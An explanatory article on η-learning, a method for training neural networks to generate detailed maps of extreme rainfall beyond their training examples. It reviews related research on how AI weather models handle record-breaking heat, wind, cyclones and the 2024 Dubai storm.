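# AI-generated scenarios of extreme rainfall beyond the training data

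## What the researchers reported and what a reader needs to know first

η-learning is a method for training a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers) to draw maps of rain heavier than any in the detailed maps it learned from. Kai Chang, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Themistoklis Sapsis, a professor of mechanical and ocean engineering there, published it in August 2026. The Greek letter eta stands for "e2a", short for Extreme Event Aware.

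If the wettest day on a city's record brought 200 mm of rain, what would a 300 mm day look like, where would the rain fall, and how large an area would it cover? This is the planner's question behind the research, and no archive contains the answer because the day has not happened. Chu (2026), in *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data*, applied these numbers to New York City when announcing the work for MIT, as an illustration, not a result. The researchers ran their tests on a block of the south-central and southeastern United States that stops well short of New York.

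Planners are interested in maps of extreme rainfall because a drainage system has to cope with a whole storm at once. An engineer can already use a long rain-gauge record to estimate how much rain the worst day in a century might bring to that gauge, but can't tell from the estimate whether the same storm would cover one neighbourhood or three counties. Sapsis gave Chu the example of Hurricane Katrina, which Sapsis counts as the kind of event that comes every 30 to 40 years. Planners would like to see what a Katrina-like storm would look like if it were severe enough to come only once in 100 years.

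The idea was about a year old when MIT announced it. Chang (2025) set out the method, some theory for it and a set of rainfall tests in *Generating Unprecedented Extreme Scenarios with Limited Data*, an MIT thesis of September 2025. A preprint followed in October 2025, *Nature Communications* published the paper on 20 August 2026, and MIT announced it four days later. On 14 September, Adrien (2026) described the work for readers of the French popular-science site Techno-Science in *Cette IA imagine des pluies extrêmes jamais observées*, which stays close to MIT's account. The main claim throughout has been that a network can generate plausible extreme events even though its training examples contain none. Chang and Sapsis suggest later uses for floods, wildfires and market crashes, but the real-world data they tested the method on was rainfall.

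### What goes in and what comes out

The network learned from pairs of maps, one coarse and one detailed, each pair showing a single day's rain. These pairs came from the first six months of a 25-year record. Chang and Sapsis also gave the network the coarse maps for all 25 years and a separate table of how often the highest value anywhere on a detailed map reaches each level. Training penalised the network for getting those frequencies wrong. Once trained, it turns a coarse map into a detailed one. The storms it generates were "never observed" only in the sense that, according to Chu, the six months of pairs contained few or no examples of the most extreme rainfall. In the main test, the researchers had counted the frequencies in the full 25 years of detailed maps, so the record already included rainfall that extreme. The target went beyond the record only in a further experiment, where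 the researchers supplied an assumed set of frequencies.

The frequency statistics limit how often the network may generate a huge value. They also lead it to generate such values in the first place, which it would be unlikely to do from six mostly ordinary months alone. Adrien's comparison of the statistics to a guard-rail that stops the network from inventing spectacular maps at random covers only the first effect.

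In the published experiments, the input is a coarse map rather than a typed question, and one trained network turns one coarse map into one detailed map. Producing thousands of different storms therefore requires thousands of coarse maps, many separately trained networks, or both. The announcement could give a different impression, because Chu describes a user prompting the algorithm with a question about a once-in-a-century storm in New York City, and Chang speaks of producing thousands of possible versions of such an event.

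### Scenarios and forecasts

A weather forecast gives the likely weather in a particular place on a particular date, so anyone can check it once that date has passed. A scenario describes weather that could happen and how rare it would be, but it gives no date, so it can't be checked in the same way. A city can use a forecast to decide when to close an underpass, and a scenario to decide how large a drain to build underneath.

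η-learning produces scenarios. Adrien is clear on this and writes that the method does not try to predict the next storm. The researchers' own vocabulary is looser. "We want to predict maps of these worst-case scenarios," Sapsis told Chu, where "predict" can only mean "generate".

No single day can show whether a scenario was right, so scenarios have to be judged in large numbers. One test is whether storms of a given size appear in the generated maps about as often as they should. Another is whether the maps look like rain, with a believable core and edges. A set of maps could pass both tests and still put a downpour over the wrong valley. That would be a failure in a forecast, but how much it matters in a scenario depends on the use. It may not matter much to someone testing a region's emergency stocks, but it will matter to someone designing a particular culvert.

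### Return periods

The stated rarity is usually a return period, the average time between events at least as large as a given one. *100 year flood*, from the United States Geological Survey (USGS), defines a 100-year storm as a rainfall event with a 1% chance of occurring in any given year. That chance is the same every year, including the year after a 100-year storm, although the name suggests that such storms come a century apart.

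The chance of meeting at least one such storm over a longer stretch follows from the chance of escaping it. In one year that is 0.99. If the years are independent, the chance of escaping for 30 years running is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, about 0.74, and so the chance of at least one 100-year storm is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of a house on a 100-year floodplain, which has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over a century the chance rises to about 63%, so a given place would have no 100-year flood in more than a third of centuries. More common floods are spaced just as irregularly. In 98 years of records from the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS scientists found gaps of 4 to 28 years between "10-year" floods.

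By the same calculation, a 25-year record has about a 22% chance of including at least one 100-year event. For six months of data, the chance is about 0.5%, ignoring seasonal variation.

The size of a 100-year event is therefore always an estimate, and often a rough one. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, the USGS estimate of the 100-year flood ranges from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second. The upper figure is about one and a half times the lower, even though the river has a gauge. A 100-year storm also does not always cause a 100-year flood. How much of the rain reaches a river depends on the storm's path across the catchment and on how wet the ground already was, which is another reason to want a map.

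### Distributions, quantiles and tails

Return periods describe a probability distribution, which gives how often each value occurs. To place a whole map in a distribution, one must first reduce it to a single number. Chang and Sapsis use the highest value anywhere on the map and call this number the observable. The user supplies a distribution of the observable, called the reference distribution, which η-learning is made to match.

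A quantile is the value below which a given share of cases falls. If the 0.99 quantile of the observable is 150 mm, 99% of the maps have a peak below 150 mm and 1% have a higher one. The tail is the far end of the distribution, which contains the rare, very large values.

The same quantile corresponds to different levels of rarity in daily and yearly data. The 0.99 quantile of *yearly* maxima is the 100-year value, because one year in a hundred exceeds it. One day in a hundred exceeds the 0.99 quantile of *daily* values, which amounts to three or four days every year. On the daily scale, a 100-year event is near the 0.99997 quantile. The network in this study works with daily maps, so a phrase like "the top 1%" refers to fairly familiar heavy rain, and a once-in-a-century day is much more extreme.

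How rare an event is also depends on what is measured. If the highest rainfall anywhere in a large region reaches some level once in 100 years, any particular town in that region will get that much rain far less often, because the peak usually falls elsewhere.

The standard statistical tool for estimating the chance of events more extreme than any in the data is the generalized extreme value distribution, or GEV. It describes the largest values from many long blocks of time, such as the wettest day of each year. Under fairly broad conditions, these maxima follow one family of curves, whatever the distribution of ordinary days looks like. Three parameters determine the curve. The location sets roughly where a typical yearly maximum lies, the scale sets how widely the maxima spread, and the shape sets how heavy the tail is. If the shape is negative, there is a ceiling that no event can exceed.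 If it is zero or positive, there is no ceiling, and the chance of ever larger events falls quickly when the shape is zero and slowly when it is positive.

The third parameter, the shape, matters most for rare events and is the hardest to estimate. Take an invented town whose yearly maxima have a location of 80 mm and a scale of 20 mm. In a middling year, the wettest day brings about 87 mm whether the shape is 0 or 0.2. The 10-year value is 125 mm with a shape of 0 and 137 mm with a shape of 0.2, a difference that could easily go undetected in a few decades of measurements. The 100-year values are 172 mm and 231 mm. Two engineers could therefore fit the same short record about equally well and differ by 59 mm in their estimates of the 100-year storm. A GEV curve extends a record by assumption as well as by evidence, and using it as the reference distribution for η-learning carries that assumption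 into the method.

### Where the maps come from

Rain gauges are scattered unevenly, but a network that learns from maps needs a value at every point on every day. Reanalysis, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) calls "maps without gaps", fills in the missing values. ECMWF's *Fact sheet* describes it as a blend of observations and past short-range forecasts rerun with a modern weather model.

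Chang and Sapsis took their rainfall data from ERA5-Land, a reanalysis that ECMWF makes by rerunning only the land part of its global ERA5 reanalysis on a finer grid, with points about 9 km apart. ECMWF explains that observations influence ERA5-Land only indirectly, through the atmospheric data that drive the land simulation. The "true" rainfall for a day in 2005 in the study is therefore the rainfall in a physically consistent reconstruction of that day, and a gauge on the ground may have recorded a different amount. The reconstruction is a sensible basis for testing a method because it provides complete maps and a clear right answer. A city that wanted to use the rainfall amounts to set building standards would also need to check how well the reconstruction reproduces the city's heaviest rainfall.

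Grids like this one take a lot of computation to produce for long periods or imagined future climates, and many climate simulations run on much coarser ones. Downscaling means producing a detailed map from a coarse one. Researchers can do it with physics, by running a finer weather model inside the coarse one, or statistically, by learning from past days how coarse and detailed maps are related. η-learning, in its rainfall application, is statistical. Chang and Sapsis made their coarse maps by keeping one point in ten along each side of the detailed grid, which leaves one value in a hundred and puts the points very roughly 100 km apart. A violent downpour 30 km across can fall between them and be almost absent from the coarse map. Many different detailed maps are compatible with one coarse map, and the network has to produce one of them.

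The network learns from the training pairs. It produces a detailed map from each coarse one, and the training program compares the result with the true detailed map point by point. The program squares each difference, averages the squares over all the points and days, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce that average. After many rounds, the network's maps come close to the true ones on the days in the examples. Chang and Sapsis trained one network only in this way, on the same pairs, as the baseline against which they compare η-learning.

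Because errors are squared, a miss of 100 mm at one point adds a hundred times as much to the average as a miss of 10 mm. This kind of training therefore puts heavy weight on extremes, provided they are among the examples. A day that is missing from the examples adds nothing to the average, however large the network's error on it would have been, and a day that appears once among hundreds adds little. The same problem affects forecasts of space weather, the disturbances that reach the Earth from the Sun. In *Forecasting rare and extreme events with machine learning*, Camporeale describes how models that minimise an average error do well in quiet conditions but lose accuracy in the rare storms that do the damage.

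## Why AI models trained on ordinary weather miss record-breaking rain

Training reduces a network's average error on its examples, so it can't correct the network's output for a kind of day missing from them. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, build on this with a theorem that gives the number of examples below which there will probably be no extreme day among them, and the minimum error this causes in the network's statistics.

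### A theorem about missing days

Write y for the true observable on a given day, here the highest rainfall anywhere on the detailed map, and ŷ for the network's version of it. Let E be the set of extreme days, those on which y passes some chosen threshold, and let δ be the chance that a randomly drawn day belongs to E. If the n training days are independent draws from the same climate, the chance that all of them miss E is (1 − δ)ⁿ. That chance is p or more as long as

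n ≤ log p / log(1 − δ).

For a 100-year day, δ is 1/36,525, because a century has 36,525 days. With p = 0.95, the formula gives n ≤ 1,873, a little over five years of daily maps. A training set of five years of independent days therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing no 100-year day. That chance drops to 50% with a 69-year record and to 5% with a record of about 300 years. A six-month record has at least a 95% chance of containing not even a ten-year day.

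Daily rainfall totals aren't independent, because one weather system can last several days and heavy rain comes in clusters. A rainfall record of a given length is therefore more likely to miss the extremes than the formula implies. Chang and Sapsis extend the theory to dependent data in the paper's supplement.

Missing examples don't by themselves make a network wrong about extreme days, since it could be right by luck. Chang and Sapsis exclude the luck by assumption. Their theorem covers what they call a *data-consistent estimator*, which is a network or other fitted rule that does better where it has data than where it has none. To make this exact, they take the error y − ŷ on each kind of day, weight it by how often such days occur, and add up the results, once over E and once over all other days. The estimator is data-consistent if, whenever the examples miss E,

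|∫ outside E (y − ŷ) dμ| ≤ C · |∫ over E (y − ŷ) dμ|, with C < 1,

where μ is the distribution of the inputs. Ordinary days are far more numerous, but they contribute less to the network's net error than the extreme days do. (The paper has an alternative condition, which adds up the absolute sizes of the errors so that overestimates can't cancel underestimates. Theorem 4 uses the net version.)

Theorem 4 then gives a lower bound. If n is within the limit above, then with probability at least p,

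W₁ ≥ (1 − C) · |∫ over E (y − ŷ) dμ|.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution of peaks and the network's, which is the average gap between their quantiles. It can't be smaller than the gap between the two means, which is the net error over E plus the net error over all other days. The errors on those other days can cancel at most a fraction C of the error over E, so W₁ is at least 1 − C times the error over E.

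Suppose the highest value on a coarse map is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 mm. The true peak on the detailed map is the same, except that it is 200 mm higher when the coarse value is above 99.9 mm. This happens on one day in a thousand, so a sample of 51 days has a 95% chance of missing it. If it does, a model that returns the coarse value unchanged fits every example perfectly, and further training on the same days can't improve it. Its predictions stop at 100 mm, while the true peaks reach 300 mm. The days above 99.9 mm contribute a net error of 200 mm × 0.001, or 0.2 mm, and the other days contribute none. The Wasserstein distance is exactly 0.2 mm, the lowest value the theorem allows.

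Chang and Sapsis trained a network on a similar problem with two inputs, placing 100 training points to avoid a narrow peak. The baseline network reproduced the surface well where it had training points but missed the peak.

The made-up case also shows how weak the bound is. If a network draws 150 mm too little on every 100-year day, those days add only 150/36,525, or about 0.004 mm, to its net error averaged over all days. The theorem therefore guarantees only a tiny gap between the distributions, and only if ordinary days contribute less than 0.004 mm of net error, which is hard for a real network to achieve. This condition matters less if the network is also too low on ordinary days, because the errors then add up instead of cancelling and the gap is larger than the theorem requires. The tiny bound is still a real limitation. The theorem helps explain why the tail goes wrong, but it is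 a poor measure of how large the error is there, which is what a planner cares about. Chang and Sapsis point out that even a small Wasserstein distance can go with a large discrepancy in the tail.

### Why more data is not enough

A network can also miss extremes that its training examples contain. Suppose a given coarse map goes with a peak rainfall of 20 mm nine times out of ten and 200 mm the tenth time. The single prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 38 mm. A network trained to minimize that error on thousands of such days will predict 38 mm every time and never produce the 200 mm storm, although hundreds of its examples contained it. Training on the average absolute error would be worse, because the best prediction would then be the median, 20 mm.

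Uncertainty about where the rain falls has a similar effect. A network that predicts a downpour at full strength but 50 km from the right spot is penalized twice, once for predicting rain that didn't fall and once for missing the rain that did. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Predicting light rain spread over the whole area scores better. Neural networks also learn broad patterns more readily than fine ones, a tendency researchers call spectral bias. All of these effects make extreme rain harder to predict, because it tends to be concentrated in small areas with sharp edges.

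Missing examples and averaging both make predicted rainfall peaks too low, but they need different fixes. More years of data or simulated storms would help with missing examples but would do little about averaging, which calls for a different training objective. Much of the disagreement about AI weather forecasts is over which of the two causes the low peaks.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

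The largest tests of how neural networks perform on unprecedented weather come from forecasting. An AI weather model takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state a few hours later, and repeats the step to reach about ten days ahead. Although this task differs from downscaling, many of these models, like the baseline network, minimise an average error on reanalysis data, in their case the global ERA5.

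*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physical model. It covers every case in 2018 and 2020 in which a point on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. Developers had trained almost all of the models on those earlier years. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighbouring points often broke their records in the same event, so there were fewer separate events.

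Across all weather in 2020, the AI models mostly beat HRES. But HRES had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), with the largest advantage at short lead times. The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they forecast fewer records than occurred.

The AI models' errors also grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record. In conference slides from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues plot the average bias of two-day forecasts for margins of up to 6 K for temperature and 6 metres per second for wind. The plots' scales extend to 5 K too cool for heat records, 10 K too warm for cold records and 12 metres per second too slow for wind records.

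A ceiling on a model's forecasts would make its errors grow in this way. If a model never forecasts above 35°C at some place, it will be at least 1 degree too low on a 36-degree day and at least 4 degrees too low on a 39-degree day. Zhang and colleagues write that the AI models behave as if they had an implicit, soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. HRES had nearly the same error on cold records no matter how far they exceeded the previous record, and it underestimated the largest heat and wind records only mildly. It calculates how the atmosphere will change from physical equations, which contain no past records. Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, explains in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) that such forecasts stay reliable when the atmosphere enters a state nobody has observed.

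A cap is only one possible behavior outside the training range. The slides from Zhang and colleagues also reproduce an experiment in which several networks fit the same training data almost perfectly but behave arbitrarily beyond it. This is consistent with the straight-line example, in which the data didn't determine whether there was a bump.

Zhang and colleagues excluded rain from the comparison because ERA5's rainfall data have substantial regional biases and depend heavily on resolution. Their result is therefore indirect evidence about rain.

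### How the scoring changes the ranking

A second difficulty with the comparison is that its main score covers only cases in which a record was broken. This favours models that forecast extremes too often, because their false alarms are not counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues discuss the problem and ran further checks that took false alarms into account. HRES still performed better in those checks.

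Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the problem in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They used several methods to score the same set of forecasts by HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, from 708 starting times in 2022. When they scored only the broken records, HRES generally did best, as before. When they used a score that also penalises false alarms, Aurora generally did best and HRES came last at longer lead times. The second score is also biased, since it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss.

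The raw counts are more informative than either ranking. They cover lead times from one to ten days.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat-record forecasts that were false alarms | Heat records forecast per record observed | Wind records missed | Wind records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 | 62% | 0.99 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 91% | 0.27 |
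| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 | 96% | 0.18 |

HRES forecast about the right number of wind records, though often at the wrong time or place, and 50% more heat records than occurred. The AI models forecast far too few of both. When Aurora forecast a heat record, it was right about 70% of the time, twice as often as HRES. A forecaster might reasonably prefer either model, depending on how much a false alarm matters. Scenarios aren't tied to a date, so what matters most for them is the number of records forecast for each one observed, and all three AI models do badly on this measure.

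Biegert and colleagues also split the scores into two parts. The first measures how well a model separates days when a record is likely from days when it isn't. The four models scored similarly on this, with Pangu-Weather the weakest. The second measures how well the forecast values match the outcomes on average, and it accounted for most of the difference between the models. The AI forecasts therefore contained roughly as much information about extremes as the HRES forecasts, but their values were too moderate.

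Values like these can be corrected afterwards. In an earlier paper, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Biegert and other colleagues recalibrated each model's forecasts against what had happened and then scored them again. GraphCast now beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time they considered, and its advantage for 24-hour rainfall was especially large at short lead times. This result is more favourable to AI than anything in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. But the recalibration relied on observed outcomes, including record-breaking ones, which someone with a short record doesn't have.

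Researchers can also change the training objective. Probabilistic AI models produce a range of possible outcomes, and developers train them with scores that reward getting the whole range right. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that such models missed far fewer heat records over land than ECMWF's physical ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points) and were well calibrated for both the frequency and intensity of extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) covers three probabilistic models and 178 tropical cyclones. The versions built for operational use also improved on the physical ensemble in several respects.

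Zhang and colleagues thought probabilistic models would probably face similar problems, because they learn from the same historical data. The new results for heat go against that prediction. If models trained on similar data with a different objective don't fall short in the same way, then averaging probably caused a good part of the shortfall, and the lack of examples caused less of it than the word "cap" suggests.

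### Taking storms out of the training data

All of these comparisons use models as their developers trained them, so it is hard to tell how any model would have performed with different training examples. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled which examples a model was trained on. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record. The researchers simulated one by removing strong cyclones from the record, training a network on the rest, and then testing its forecasts of the strongest cyclones.

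Researchers trained two versions of the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Cyclones are stronger when the pressure at their centre is lower, so for one version they removed every sample in which sea-level pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed about a quarter of the data, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For the control version, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong cyclones. They trained each version five times from different random starting values and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

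The versions did about equally well on everyday weather and the tracks of the cyclones. For Hurricane Lee of 2023, pressure fell below 970 hPa in almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions. The version without strong cyclones had Lee weaken at first and then recover slowly, with its pressure above 980 hPa throughout the five days. Over all 20 cyclones, that version's forecasts barely got below 980 hPa. When the researchers started it from a cyclone stronger than any in its training data, it weakened the cyclone towards the strengths it had learned from. The control version had lost just as much data and still did well, so the missing cyclones must be the cause of the weak forecasts.

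When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, FourCastNet did forecast that Category 5 cyclones in that basin would strengthen, many of them to well below 970 hPa. It performed worse than the full version overall, but about equally well on 3 of the 13 western Pacific cyclones. It had evidently learned something from strong cyclones in one ocean that applied to those in another.

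The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help because similar pressure alone wasn't enough. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing moisture, and the relation between pressure and wind differs between the two.

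### The Dubai storm

The cyclone experiment grew out of work on a storm that flooded Dubai in mid-April 2024, killing five people and causing insured losses of about US$3 billion. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how three AI models had forecast the storm. In ERA5, rainfall over a 100 by 100 km square around the city averaged 60 mm in 12 hours, and a few places nearby had more than 100 mm. The highest 12-hour average for the square between 1979 and 2021 was 33 mm.

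GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's own AI model, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. Over the whole event their totals were only about 10% and 15% too low. GraphCast still gave more than 40 mm eight days ahead, and AIFS did about as well at seven to eight days. FuXi had the timing and the place right, but five days ahead it reached only about 25 mm, less than the old maximum. One day ahead it reached 44 mm. (ECMWF's physical model also forecast the storm quite accurately.)

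A model that could not exceed the local record could not have forecast 50 mm of rain around Dubai. Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might exceed such a record. In *extrapolation*, it learns from weaker storms how a stronger one would behave, and so can forecast strengths that the training data don't contain. In *translocation*, it learns from storms of the same kind elsewhere that were at least as strong. The training data contained many such storms. The amount of moisture flowing north was unprecedented around Dubai, but neither it nor the rainfall was unprecedented for the Northern Hemisphere between 20° and 50°N.

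To find out which of the two GraphCast had relied on, the researchers trained it further on altered data. They left the data for the Dubai area unchanged and capped the rainfall in similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm in 12 hours. The forecast for Dubai fell from over 50 mm to slightly more than 30 mm. The altered model still reproduced the storm's winds and pressure, and its global accuracy hardly changed in 72 test forecasts spread over 2024. Sun and colleagues conclude that GraphCast had applied what it learned about heavy rain in other regions to Dubai.

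The experiment shows that rainfall elsewhere affects the forecast for Dubai, but it is weaker evidence that GraphCast can't extrapolate. It capped the rain in storms instead of leaving the storms out, which teaches the network that a huge flow of moisture brings only 30 mm. Even a network that had correctly learned how rain increases with moisture would have unlearned it. The cyclone experiment avoids this problem because the researchers deleted the storms altogether and trained the network from scratch. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous demonstration for rain would need the same procedure, which they considered too expensive for GraphCast or AIFS.

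They also tested GraphCast on storms that were among the heaviest anywhere, using the five wettest 12-hour episodes of 2020 to 2023 from storms like Dubai's. Each peaked at roughly 90 to 100 mm, which was within the range of GraphCast's training data because that data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast forecast peaks of only 30 to 60 mm. For the Florida storm of December 2023, it forecast about 60 mm, compared with 90 mm in ERA5.

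Averaging probably accounts for some of the shortfall. A lack of stronger examples can't explain these failures, although such examples were certainly few. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai also suggest that averaging played a part. It forecast 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead for the same storm. The storm was equally rare in both cases, but more was uncertain at five days. FuXi's developers had also tuned it to keep the average error low over long lead times, which encourages smooth maps.

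Researchers in Belgium have designed a test that comes closer to the planner's problem. Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?* at the European Meteorological Society's meeting in September 2026. They train one network on the output of a detailed climate simulation of western Europe, with points 4 km apart, and another on the same output with the heaviest rainfall masked. They then calculate each network's return levels, the amounts of rain that go with given return periods, for durations from an hour to several days, and compare them with the simulation's. The abstract gives no results. The test is valuable because it measures how often a network produces extreme rain, and because the simulation provides the correct return levels for comparison.

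### How far the findings conflict

Zhang and colleagues found that models fell short when a place broke its own record. Sun and colleagues found that two models forecast about one and a half times the local record for a storm in Dubai. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues averaged over hundreds of thousands of records, and models that fall short on average can still forecast some records well. Zhang and colleagues mention the Dubai forecast and suggest that a model may cope with a new event if it resembles past extremes from other regions. Both groups agree that these models have trouble going beyond the strongest comparable weather in their training data.

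The two groups disagree about where the limit lies. Zhang and colleagues describe a cap at a local value. If translocation works well, a local record should not be much of an obstacle, because for most records a stronger event of the same kind will have happened somewhere else. The findings may differ because heat transfers less well than rain, since the temperature at a point depends so much on altitude, soil and distance from the sea. Neither group has tested this.

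Averaging would explain part of the local cap even if the training data imposed no limit. Suppose that, five days ahead, 30, 34 and 38 degrees are equally likely. The forecast with the smallest average error is 34 degrees. If only the days that reached 38 are scored, that forecast is always 4 degrees too low, and if still hotter days were possible, the shortfall would grow with the heat. Zhang and colleagues select days this way for their main score. But HRES had its biggest advantage at short lead times, when there is less uncertainty to average over, so averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

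Researchers could settle much of this with the existing records. They would check whether the training data contain an equally strong event of the same kind in another region for each record, then compare the errors on records with and without such an event. If Sun and colleagues are right, the large errors should be mostly on the records without one. Repeating the comparison with probabilistic models would show how much of the remaining error comes from averaging. For rain, researchers would also have to remove the heavy storms from the training data and retrain, as in the cyclone experiment, instead of capping them.

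The baseline network of Chang and Sapsis is in a worse position than any of these forecasting models because it has only six months of training pairs from part of one country, while they have several decades of data from the whole globe. Translocation can't help it much either, because the observable is the highest value anywhere on the map. A network that moves a storm from Texas to Alabama produces something new for Alabama but leaves that highest value unchanged. To raise it beyond the examples, the network has to extrapolate, and in the cyclone experiment the examples alone were not enough for that.

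## How η-learning adds the statistics of extreme rain to training

η-learning gives the network information that the training pairs lack, by adding a second term to the quantity that training minimises. The new term measures how far the frequencies of the network's rainfall peaks are from the frequencies the user has supplied. A program can calculate it without a detailed map of a single extreme day.

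### From a coarse map to one number

Chang and Sapsis write the problem as a chain,

x → u → g(u),

in which x is a coarse map, u is the detailed map of the same day, and g(u) is the observable. In the rainfall tests, x has 128 values, u has 12,800, and g picks the largest of them. The network has to learn only the step from x to u, because g is a fixed formula.

The user chooses g, ideally so that its unusual values correspond to unusual maps. The average over the map could replace the maximum, but a network could then match the distribution of averages by spreading moderate rain over the whole region, without any violent downpour. The maximum does not measure the area of a storm, because it is the same for a map with one cell at 200 mm as for a map with a thousand such cells.

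Each coarse map gives one peak, so thousands of them give a distribution of peaks. This distribution depends on the network's internal numbers, so training can change it. η-learning compares it with the reference distribution. Chu calls the frequencies in the reference distribution "point statistics". The name is slightly confusing because these frequencies describe the highest value anywhere on the map, and its location changes from day to day.

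### The two terms of the objective

η-learning looks for the network φ that minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(φ, xᵢ, uᵢ) + λ · W₁(ν_φ, ν₀).

The sum runs over the n training pairs, and ℓ is the squared error of the network's map on pair i. In the second term, ν_φ is the distribution of the network's peaks, ν₀ is the reference distribution, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between them. The positive number λ weights the second term. Setting λ to zero gives the baseline network's objective.

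In the rainfall tests, the squared error used 180 training pairs. The penalty does not require detailed maps, so it could use all 9,044 coarse maps in the record.

The pairs and the penalty also carry different information. The network learns from the penalty only how large the peaks should be and how often each size should occur. A network trained on the penalty alone could leave every map dry except for one cell in the north-west corner, and the penalty would be zero as long as that cell's values had exactly the right frequencies. The maps would be useless. The reference distribution contains no dates or places, so the network has to learn everything about the shape of a storm from the pairs, including where the rain falls relative to the coarse values, how quickly it weakens away from the centre, and how the wet areas are arranged. Chang and Sapsis also attribute the spatial structure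 of the generated storms to the pairs.

The squared error rules out the trick with the corner cell on the 180 training days, because the resulting maps would have very large errors. It discourages the trick only indirectly on other days. The network uses the same internal numbers to produce every map, so if it draws sensible rain on the training days, it will tend to do so on other days too. Many networks can still fit the pairs and match the reference distribution equally well while placing the extreme rain in different locations.

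The penalty also counteracts averaging. In the earlier example, a coarse map goes with a peak of 20 mm nine times out of ten and 200 mm the tenth, and the baseline network always gives 38 mm. Real coarse maps are never identical, so a network can use small differences between them to draw 200 mm on a tenth of these days and 20 mm on the rest, which makes the penalty zero. But if those differences are unrelated to the true rainfall, the network will usually choose the wrong days, and its average squared error on the peak will be 5,832, twice the 2,916 from always giving 38 mm. The method therefore loses some day-by-day accuracy, and λ sets how much loss is allowed in training.

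### How the distance works

In general, the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, where moving a share of the probability costs that share multiplied by how far it moves. Finding the cheapest way is a hard optimisation problem for distributions of whole maps. Faster approximate methods exist, but they introduce statistical bias. For distributions of a single number, one only has to sort the values and compare those of equal rank:

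W₁(ν_φ, ν₀) = ∫₀¹ |Q_φ(q) − Q₀(q)| dq.

Q_φ(q) is the q-quantile of the network's peaks and Q₀(q) is the same quantile of the reference distribution. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gaps at selected levels q. The example below uses three levels and invented numbers.

| Quantile level | Network's peak | Reference peak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 mm | 23 mm | 3 mm |
| 0.90 | 60 mm | 75 mm | 15 mm |
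| 0.99 | 90 mm | 150 mm | 60 mm |

The average gap is (3 + 15 + 60) / 3 = 26 mm. The network can reduce this average by making its wettest days wetter, especially at the top level, where the gap is 60 mm.

The formula compares values of the same rank and ignores their dates. If the wettest day in the record was in May and the network's wettest day is in October, the distance is still zero as long as the two series have equal values at every rank.

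This simplicity depends on having one number per map. A planner might want the right distribution of storm areas as well as of peaks. Chang and Sapsis suggest either combining several numbers into one severity score or adding a separate penalty for each. With separate penalties, the computation grows only in proportion to the number of penalties, but they don't constrain how the numbers vary together. A network could get the distributions of peaks and areas right and still put its highest peaks in its smallest storms when the real ones occur in the largest. Preventing this would require a distance between joint distributions, which the present theory and algorithm don't cover.

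### Why the penalty covers only the top of the distribution

The three levels in the example give the 0.99 quantile a third of the weight, but in the exact integral the whole top 1% of the distribution has only 1% of the weight. A network that is 60 mm too low throughout the top 1% therefore adds only 0.6 mm to the distance, while an error of 1 mm on all other days adds 0.99 mm. Removing the 1 mm error would reduce the distance more, even though only the larger error is dangerous. A program that chose its levels evenly between 0 and 1 would also place few of them in the top 1%.

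For this reason, Chang and Sapsis choose a cutoff τ and average the gaps only above it:

1/(1 − τ) · ∫ from τ to 1 of |Q_φ(q) − Q₀(q)| dq.

With τ at 0.99, the 60 mm shortfall counts as 60 mm. The η-learning paper recommends a τ of about 0.95 or 0.975. Its main rainfall test uses 0.989, where the reference peak is about 150 mm, a level exceeded on about four days a year.

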